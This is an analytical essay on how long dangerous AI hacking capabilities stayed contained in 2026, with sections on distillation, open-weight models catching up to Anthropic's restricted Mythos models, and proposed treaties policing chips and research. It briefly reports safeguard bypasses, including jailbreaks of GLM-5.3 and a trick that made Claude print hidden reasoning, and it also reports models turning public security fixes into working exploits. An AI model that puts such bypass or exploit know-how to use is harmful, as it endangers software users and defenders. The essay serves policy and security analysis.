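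Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved anyone's model. Some evidence comes from outside the dispute. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, banned the practice in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. Chinese developers seem to use distillation widely, but it is unclear how much of their progress depends on it.

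A developer that trains its model on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation, can copy only what those answers contain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. K3 does well on general tests, but in the joint British and American evaluation it failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks. The leading American models gained full control in 20, with their filters switched off. The Decoder suggests that distillation would produce this pattern, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain little to learn from. Moonshot may also have had less computing power or put less effort into hacking skills.

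If The Decoder is right, filters on a closed model stop individual customers from misusing dangerous skills and also slow the spread of those skills. The filters can't block everything, though, because customers pay for programming help, which overlaps with hacking.

Developers have started to make distillation harder. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models, and has closed a loophole that let users trick Claude into printing it. In October, the company said early results showed that its measures had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%. A developer can protect a model even better by offering it only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but then most defenders can't use it either.

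### Why a model judged safe may not stay safe

People can also make an existing model more capable without training a new one. Alibaba published the weights of its Qwen2.5 models in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released versions that it had retrained on answers from its R1 model. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 28.9%, so the starting model still limited what retraining could achieve. R1's answers weren't available when Qwen2.5 came out, so nobody testing it then could have used them to find out how capable it might become.

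A user can make a model more capable without changing its weights by connecting it to tools that search the web, run programs or scan a network, or by giving it more time to work on a problem. A search tool can partly undo a safeguard that relies on the model lacking certain knowledge, such as O'Brien and colleagues' filtering of training data.

More computing can also make an unreliable ability useful by allowing more attempts. Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This overstates the attacker's chances against real defenders, who might notice the failed attempts. But an attacker with many weakly protected targets could fail often and still succeed against some of them.

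Teaching models to reason at length improved performance on some tests by as much as the invention of the Transformer had, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Toner worries that a future technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Defenders would then have little or no adaptation buffer, because attackers would already have the weights.

For now, attackers' skills limit what they can do. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, security consultant Jason Baker thinks many of the AI-written exploits and malware found so far are not very good.

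A safety test measures what a model can do with the methods its testers know about. Tse and colleagues sensibly advise testing the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could produce, but in two years that attacker will have better methods. Since the developer of an open-weight model can't add safeguards later, it needs to leave a safety margin before release. There is little evidence on how large that margin should be, and most of the clearest examples of later improvement involve mathematics and general tests, not hacking or biology.

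### A reservoir of public knowledge

Smallpox infected only people, so it had no animal reservoir like the monkeys from which yellow fever returned. For an AI capability, public knowledge is comparable to such a reservoir. If every copy of one dangerous model disappeared, published research, open-weight models, training data and the experience of people who have built such models would remain.

In one respect this reservoir is worse than an animal one, such as the monkeys that carry yellow fever, because research keeps making a given capability cheaper to rebuild. Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

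In one respect, a dangerous AI capability is easier to contain than a virus carried by monkeys, which can cause an outbreak without anyone intending it. A model returns only if someone decides to build it, obtains enough chips and does the work. Governments can try to interfere with each of these steps, although the projects they have to find get smaller each year as the technology improves.

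## How long did containment of the 2026 hacking models last?

In April 2026 Anthropic had the most capable publicly tested hacking model, and it refused to put the model on general sale. By November anyone could download a model of about the same ability. The capability was unavailable to the public for roughly five to seven months, depending on which hacking skill is measured. Two restrictions, one by Anthropic and one by the US government, caused an unknown part of that delay.

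### April: Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and withheld it from commercial release, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). Only the defenders in Project Glasswing could use it, including Mozilla, Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic staff explain that the company expected other developers to reach the same level and wanted to give defenders a head start.

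Anthropic was mainly containing the ability to write exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months). The evidence of a jump in finding flaws is weaker. AISLE, a security start-up, says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of free software, and raised four false alarms. Much of the ability to find flaws was probably publicly available before April.

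Another American company, OpenAI, nearly caught up within weeks. On 30 April UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No model before Mythos Preview had completed it. For about three weeks at most, Anthropic was the only company whose model could do so. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards.

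That comparison overstated GPT-5.5's strength relative to Mythos Preview, because UK AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to defenders. In a May retest, the stronger version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

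### June: the government withdraws two models

Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June, and had also begun offering Fable 5 to the general public. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get government approval before any foreign national used either model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic can't check the nationality of so many users, so it had to shut both models down for everyone, as Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains.

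According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, because it had never enforced its control on model weights. Anthropic said the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the method was narrow and the risk no different from that of models already on the market, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

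About two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports. Both models returned in full on 1 July, according to a later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

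Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the withdrawal. Axios wrote that it rivalled GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working independently on long tasks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the counterpart of UK AISI, found that it did not match them at hacking. CAISI used ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. A model scores points for each stage of an attack it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

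A foreign hacker who lost access to Anthropic's models in June could not have replaced them with GLM-5.2. OpenAI was a more likely alternative. It had just made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that this model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

The withdrawal contained the models for 19 days at most. It also took them away from defenders, though some got Mythos 5 back sooner. The order may matter more as a precedent. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the order turned a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models into an emerging licensing system.

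### July: open models are at February's level

In a July study, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models. The study's 70 narrow tasks covered four levels of difficulty: 18 suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

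The four-month figure comes from GLM-5.2, which matched both Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on these tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before V4-Pro.

Open models did worse on the 32-step attack. UK AISI ran it ten times per model, with up to 100 million tokens each time. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models for hacking. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

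The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task and GLM-5.2 about $6, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 28 cents. An attacker for whom the weaker second pair was good enough could therefore make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and running an open model elsewhere may cost more or less.

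UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so its study probably underestimates them slightly. It regards the result on long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks to test on. The test also can't show whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The study doesn't cover biology or any other danger.

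Most importantly, the four-month figure meant that open models had reached the level of February, before the jump that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6. The figure didn't predict when open models would match Mythos Preview.

Moonshot released the next open-weight model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while leading American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

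On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack and the leading American models reached step 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, which was still a warning because only four publicly released closed models had completed it before. More than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the restriction on it still seemed to be keeping open-weight models from matching it.

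### August to December: open models catch up

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It had trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them.

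*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the results Anthropic published on 29 September from testing GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 scored zero on those 100 tasks.

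The difference on ExploitBench could easily be chance. If the attempts were independent and the two models equally good, a gap of at least six successes would appear about half the time. But with numbers this small, Mythos Preview could also be up to about 60% more successful. The result shows that GLM-5.3 had reached roughly the same class, which is enough to worry about, but it doesn't show that the two models were equal.

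Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting a free competitor as dangerous, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. Twelve days earlier, CAISI had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had seen from an open model, though behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

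Epoch AI gave a less dramatic estimate on 16 October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the best closed models of six to seven months earlier in hacking. Counting back from August, that is the level of January or February, before Mythos Preview. In May, Epoch AI had put the lag in general ability at only four months, according to its page on open-weight models, so open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability.

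One week after Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training in the later phases. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws rose from 33.3% for K3 to 81% for K3.1 Pro. It would have been 90.5% if Moonshot had not removed hacking material from the training data. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7%. The reassuring result from July was therefore out of date after three months, and Moonshot had not needed to train a new model from scratch.

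Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The following month, UK AISI found that the model performed comparably to Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. Neither model completed the institute's hardest simulated attack. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach that level and concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has "broadly held".

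The main comparisons are these, with the time counted to the release of the open model's weights:

| Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | What the test measured | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 32-step attack | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (late August) | Mythos Preview (April), roughly | Writing exploits | Just under 5 months |
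| GLM-5.3 (late August) | Best closed models of early 2026 | Epoch AI's index of many cyber tests | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | Mythos 5 (June) | Three new simulated networks | About 5 months |

### Why the answers differ

Some of the spread comes from the kind of task. A developer can train a model directly on a narrow skill such as writing exploits. A long attack also requires the model to remember what it has found, recover from mistakes and choose what to do next. GLM-5.2 was therefore four months behind on tests of narrow skills and almost seven on tests of long attacks. Epoch AI's index mixes many tests, which may be why GLM-5.3 looks further behind there than on exploits alone.

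The measured lag also depends on the choice of reference model. Most of these studies start with an open model and find the earlier closed model it resembles. That method can give a short lag even when the leading closed models are far ahead. In July the best open models matched closed models only four to seven months older, yet K3 scored less than half the average of the American leaders on ExploitBench because those leaders had improved so much since February. To learn how long Mythos Preview's abilities stayed contained, testers had to wait until an open model matched them.

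The name "Mythos" also covers models of different ability. The early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, the April version was considerably better at exploits, and Mythos 5 was slightly better still. On one set of long attacks designed by Irregular, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Mythos 5 in 36.7%. A model that equals Mythos 5 on long attacks has therefore probably passed Mythos Preview too. But Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model by December, so matching it doesn't mean that open models had caught up with the leading ones.

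Results also depend on how hard the testers try. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint test published about two weeks later. One of UK AISI's simulated attacks with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, but a serious attacker might spend thousands. An attacker could also retrain an open model, which the testers did not try. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, and UK AISI tested the version of K3.1 Pro from which Moonshot had removed hacking material. The measured lags are therefore more likely too long than too short.

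For criminals, the gap may be smaller still, because the testers had switched off the American models' filters, which paying customers have to get past. An open model that is five months behind may therefore be more useful to an attacker than a better model that blocks the request. GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten of CAISI's exploit-writing tasks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

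### From simulations to real software

The simulated company network in the July tests had no active defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers had made sure that a route through it existed, and every attack began inside the network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from K3's one success that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone gave it a way in. That is a danger to many organisations, but the result is weak evidence of whether K3 could attack a bank with a security team.

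When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update, so an attacker can work out the flaw from the correction. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to exploit this gap (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The resulting web page would have let an attacker read files on the computer of anyone who opened it.

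Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on experiments and on building a realistic test environment. A real attacker might not need to repeat all that work, but the $1,000 figure alone understates how difficult the task was.

GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, even though Ament and colleagues spent about another $100,000 trying. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Still, a lag measured in months is a poor guide to what attackers can do. By October the public could download a model that reliably broke into one widely used browser but failed to break into another after similar spending.

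### What the restriction bought

An open model took just under five months to match Mythos Preview at writing exploits, from 7 April until Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. For long attacks, the delay was probably no more than about seven months, because K3.1 Pro, whose weights were available in November, matched the slightly stronger Mythos 5. An earlier open model may have already matched Mythos Preview on long attacks. GLM-5.3 had not yet caught up on Epoch AI's broader index in August, which also suggests the longer delay.

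Those months helped the selected defenders, who used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But the restriction did not cause the whole delay. Even if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, it would almost certainly have kept the weights private and added safeguards, as it did with Fable 5. Other developers would still have had to build their own model before anyone could download an equivalent. The restriction added protection against customers who might have got past the safeguards, plus any extra time competitors needed because they couldn't use the model.

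That extra time is impossible to measure. With access to Mythos Preview, Chinese developers might have trained their models on its answers and caught up sooner. But OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview within weeks without needing Anthropic's permission, and Z.AI improved GLM-5.3 by having it practise hacking tasks. Anthropic's announcement may have encouraged competitors by showing them what was possible.

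A rough comparison with earlier models suggests that restricting access to Mythos Preview did little to slow other developers. Anthropic sold Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 openly, and an open-weight model matched them after just under seven months on long attacks and four months on narrow tasks. For Mythos Preview, the delays were at most about seven months and just under five. If the restriction had greatly slowed competitors, these delays should have been clearly longer than those for the Opus models.

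This comparison could be misleading, though, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. If a model seven months ahead of the trend would normally take longer to match, similar delays might mean that open-weight developers had become faster, regardless of what Anthropic did. The two pairs of figures also come from different tests. The closest thing to a control is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released publicly around the same time. But it was clearly weaker at writing exploits, so open models would probably have matched it sooner anyway.

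## Could chips, research and training be policed worldwide?

Anthropic and the US government restricted Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 only after Anthropic had trained them. Governments could act earlier, by controlling the chips, research and training runs that produce such models. The case for global containment is strongest at this stage, because nobody can steal or publish a model that doesn't exist, and a large data centre is far harder to hide than a file.

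### Chips, secrets and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues divide their nonproliferation programme into compute security, information security and AI security. Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from terrorists and small pariah states. They focus on chips partly because a model's capabilities depend heavily on computing power. They cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train models and the models' scores on standard tests.

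Chip makers and dealers would apply for a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Chip makers would also add security features to firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip. A chip can estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from known places. It could then switch itself off in a forbidden country. It could also stop working unless its maker regularly renewed an electronic permit. Data centres would report resales, admit inspectors, monitor their chips with tamper-evident cameras and show that they had destroyed any chips they scrapped.

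For information security, developers would limit each employee's access to weights and research, and governments would help them vet staff. Hendrycks and colleagues intend these measures to stop terrorists and ideological leakers but not a superpower's spies, partly because many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and forcing them out would send their skills abroad. They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

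AI security covers models that the public can use. Besides the usual refusals and filters, developers would check the identity of customers who need help with sensitive biology, and governments would test these safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer not to license models, because good practice changes every year. They would instead presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm.

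This programme is weakest against small operations, such as Toner's example of someone with eight chips in a basement. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but that is true only of big ones.

### A treaty to cap training

The programme also leaves the major powers free to train what they like, restrained mainly by the threat of sabotage. Some treaty proposals would bind them too. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone could use to develop an AI system. The most detailed recent draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

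The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Anyone could use up to 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Training with more than 10²⁴ would be illegal, with approved exceptions such as medical technology. For models that already existed, the limit on further training would be 10²³.

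These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used about three times the maximum training compute. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft puts the number above 10²⁵ at about 30. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

Governments would enforce the limits by moving AI chips into registered facilities. The rule would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of AI computing power. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab.

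Under the draft treaty, a government suspected of hiding chips would have 24 hours to admit inspectors. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and the council would start with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The drafters also expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies.

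The draft also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Researchers could still apply AI to particular problems such as medical diagnosis.

The drafters expect the restrictions to end, but think they might have to last for decades. Most similar proposals also treat their restrictions as temporary, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which found that none of the comparable arms control and environmental treaties sets out what would have to happen for the whole treaty to lapse. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for raising the limit. The proposed AI treaties would therefore impose a very long delay, which is less than full global containment.

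### Why chips are easier to find than weights

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies make most of the special memory the chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record almost every new chip.

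Large groups of chips are also easy to spot. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. A site like that needs its own transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Small groups are harder to find, because sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

The draft gives figures for how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the forbidden level, and when governments could expect to have registered them:

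| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How hard it is to find | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Becoming difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult | Year 2 |

The timetable is well chosen because, at all but the largest sites, a forbidden run started on the day the treaty took effect would not quite be finished when the cluster had to be registered. A site with 100,000 chips could finish such a run in only three hours, so inspectors would have to be there from the start. The timetable also works only if governments find the clusters on time, and the drafters are unsure about the smaller ones. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 chips, but in their own plan the drafters expect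 this to take two years.

### Chips that have already gone missing

Governments have already lost track of far more than 16 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade records are another sign of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* points out that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

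Even the manufacturer can have trouble finding chips it has sold. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, bought at least 136,000 chips from Nvidia. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them when it audited the company in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

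Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Rented chips would be less of a problem for a treaty than smuggled ones, since inspectors could monitor the data centres that house them.

If China joined a training treaty, Chinese companies would have less reason to smuggle chips, because members could buy them legally. Inspectors would still have to find the chips already smuggled under false paperwork, and the Chinese government might prefer to leave some of them unregistered.

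So many AI chips already exist that even a tiny unregistered share would matter. Epoch AI says 660,000 H100s was roughly 3% of the world total at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. If governments registered 99.9% of those, 22,000 would remain unregistered. Their owners could split them into 220 clusters of 100, each able to complete a forbidden training run in about four months.

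The stock is also growing fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped chips it makes with Google that were equivalent to two million H100s, three times the estimated total smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

China's own chip industry is small by comparison. In a piece published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. That is reassuring if the aim is to keep China behind at the frontier, but it still leaves many chips to track under a treaty that has to account for every cluster of more than 16 H100s. The low end of the estimate is 62,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's B300, a much newer model than the H100. China could also expand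 production outside the American and Taiwanese supply chain.

Distributed training would let an evader use several small sites instead of one large one. Seven sites with 15 H100s each could perform 10²⁴ operations in under four months if the slow connections between them did not delay training. They would cause some delay, but developers are learning to manage slow connections. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters, which took about 6 × 10²² operations. The draft counts machines that train a model together as one cluster, wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to discover that the machines were connected.

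### A limit that has to keep falling

Better training methods are a bigger problem than smuggling, because they weaken the limit even if nobody cheats. Suppose governments decide that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would be dangerous, and ban anything larger. If the computing needed for the same capability falls threefold a year, they have to divide the limit by three each year to keep that capability out of reach:

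10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴ = 10²⁶ ÷ 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

After four years the limit has fallen about a hundredfold. The next table shows how many H100s a developer would need to reach it in 100 days, at the speed the draft assumes. The costs use the 2025 price, and the last column is a rough guess at how many organisations own that much hardware.

| Years later | Limit (operations) | H100s needed | Cost of the chips | Owners to watch |
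|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 11,700 | $370 million | Dozens |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 | $41 million | Hundreds |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 140 | $4.5 million | Thousands |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 16 | $500,000 | Tens of thousands |

At first, inspectors would mostly deal with the largest AI and cloud companies and a few governments. By the fourth year they would also have to watch universities, start-ups and ordinary businesses, and by the sixth a developer could stay within the draft's 16-chip allowance. If the computing needed fell tenfold a year, the central estimate for all phases of training, the limit would drop after four years to 10²², which a single H100 could reach in about four months.

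The draft's own limit has the same weakness. After four years of progress at the threefold rate, developers could build with about 1.2 × 10²² operations what had previously taken 10²⁴. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could perform that many operations in nine days.

The treaty's technical staff could propose lower limits, and their director could impose one for 30 days in an emergency. The United States and China would both have to agree to keep it longer. They would have to repeatedly agree to restrict more of their own companies and universities, with no visible disaster to justify it.

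Finke also notes that a fixed limit on computing would not stop AI from improving, because developers would still get better data and methods. The MIRI draft restricts research for this reason. It says that without such restrictions, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it could be done. The proposal therefore depends on slowing the progress of ideas, which are much harder to inspect than chips.

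### Can governments verify a ban on research?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible measures. Eight target secret projects, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, international search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to known organisations such as OpenAI, which might have to accept resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers and reviews of research before publication. Five apply to registered chips. The other three are meant to stop the spread of methods, data and AI models that can do AI research themselves.

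One of the better ideas is for inspectors to check the training code on large registered clusters for undeclared methods. Researchers need large computers to prove that a method works, so a secret team might invent something on a few hidden chips but would probably want a registered cluster to make full use of it. Inspections could not catch a team that also had a large secret data centre, which the paper considers the hardest problem.

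Much useful research needs very little hardware. The paper cites a study by Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The paper identifies no reliable way to find all clusters this small, and even the draft's 16-chip limit would permit them.

There are fewer researchers to watch than chips. The paper puts the number who matter at thousands or tens of thousands, and most of them would probably obey the law. Criminalising the research would, by the paper's guess, cut total effort to 1–10% of its previous level.

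If the computing needed falls threefold a year, it falls a hundredfold in about four years. With a tenth of the research effort, that would take about 40 years if progress slowed in proportion. But progress might slow much less, because the people who carried on could be unusually capable, and a single important discovery can be worth years of ordinary work. The Transformer alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold, according to one estimate the drafters cite.

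AI models could also replace the missing researchers. A model that can do AI research has no colleagues who might report it, and anyone with its weights can make more copies. The paper proposes scanning what people ask AI models to do, and letting registered chips run only approved models. But users may disguise their requests, and neither measure works on chips that inspectors don't know about. An early agreement is therefore much easier to verify than a late one, because a secret project needs human experts until models can do most of the work.

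Some of the other measures are weaker than they sound. Lie detectors are unreliable. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand inspections at short notice, but none has ever done so. Whistleblowers look more promising, because even a well-hidden project needs staff who could report it. The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, but people who report a secret state project would risk much more than their jobs.

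### What enforcement would cost

A research ban would put thousands of people under surveillance for what they know. Governments might track where AI researchers work, question them about their projects and read their papers before publication. Scanning requests to AI models would affect ordinary users as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that governments could use some of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

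The world would also lose the benefits of better models. People could keep using existing models, and the draft allows specialised ones for medicine and self-driving cars. But the ban would stop most progress in general-purpose AI, including models that help defenders find software flaws. If the ban held, those defenders would at least not face attacks from more capable models.

The United States and China would hold most of the power, at least at first, and each could veto decisions. Countries outside the treaty would lose legal access to AI chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre if they had credible evidence that someone there was trying to build superintelligence. The drafters accept that the treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think superintelligence creates more, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology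 ever built. This is a reasonable answer if superintelligence is close, but it does little to justify using the same powers to stop criminals from getting better hacking tools.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more general argument for extreme enforcement in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Deterring nearly everyone would not be enough there, because a few people would still want to use one.

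Bostrom concludes that a civilisation that drew such a ball would need policing that could stop almost any individual, and global governance that could stop any state. His most extreme example is a tag that everyone must wear, with cameras and microphones that computers monitor constantly. He does not recommend introducing it now, and he leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball.

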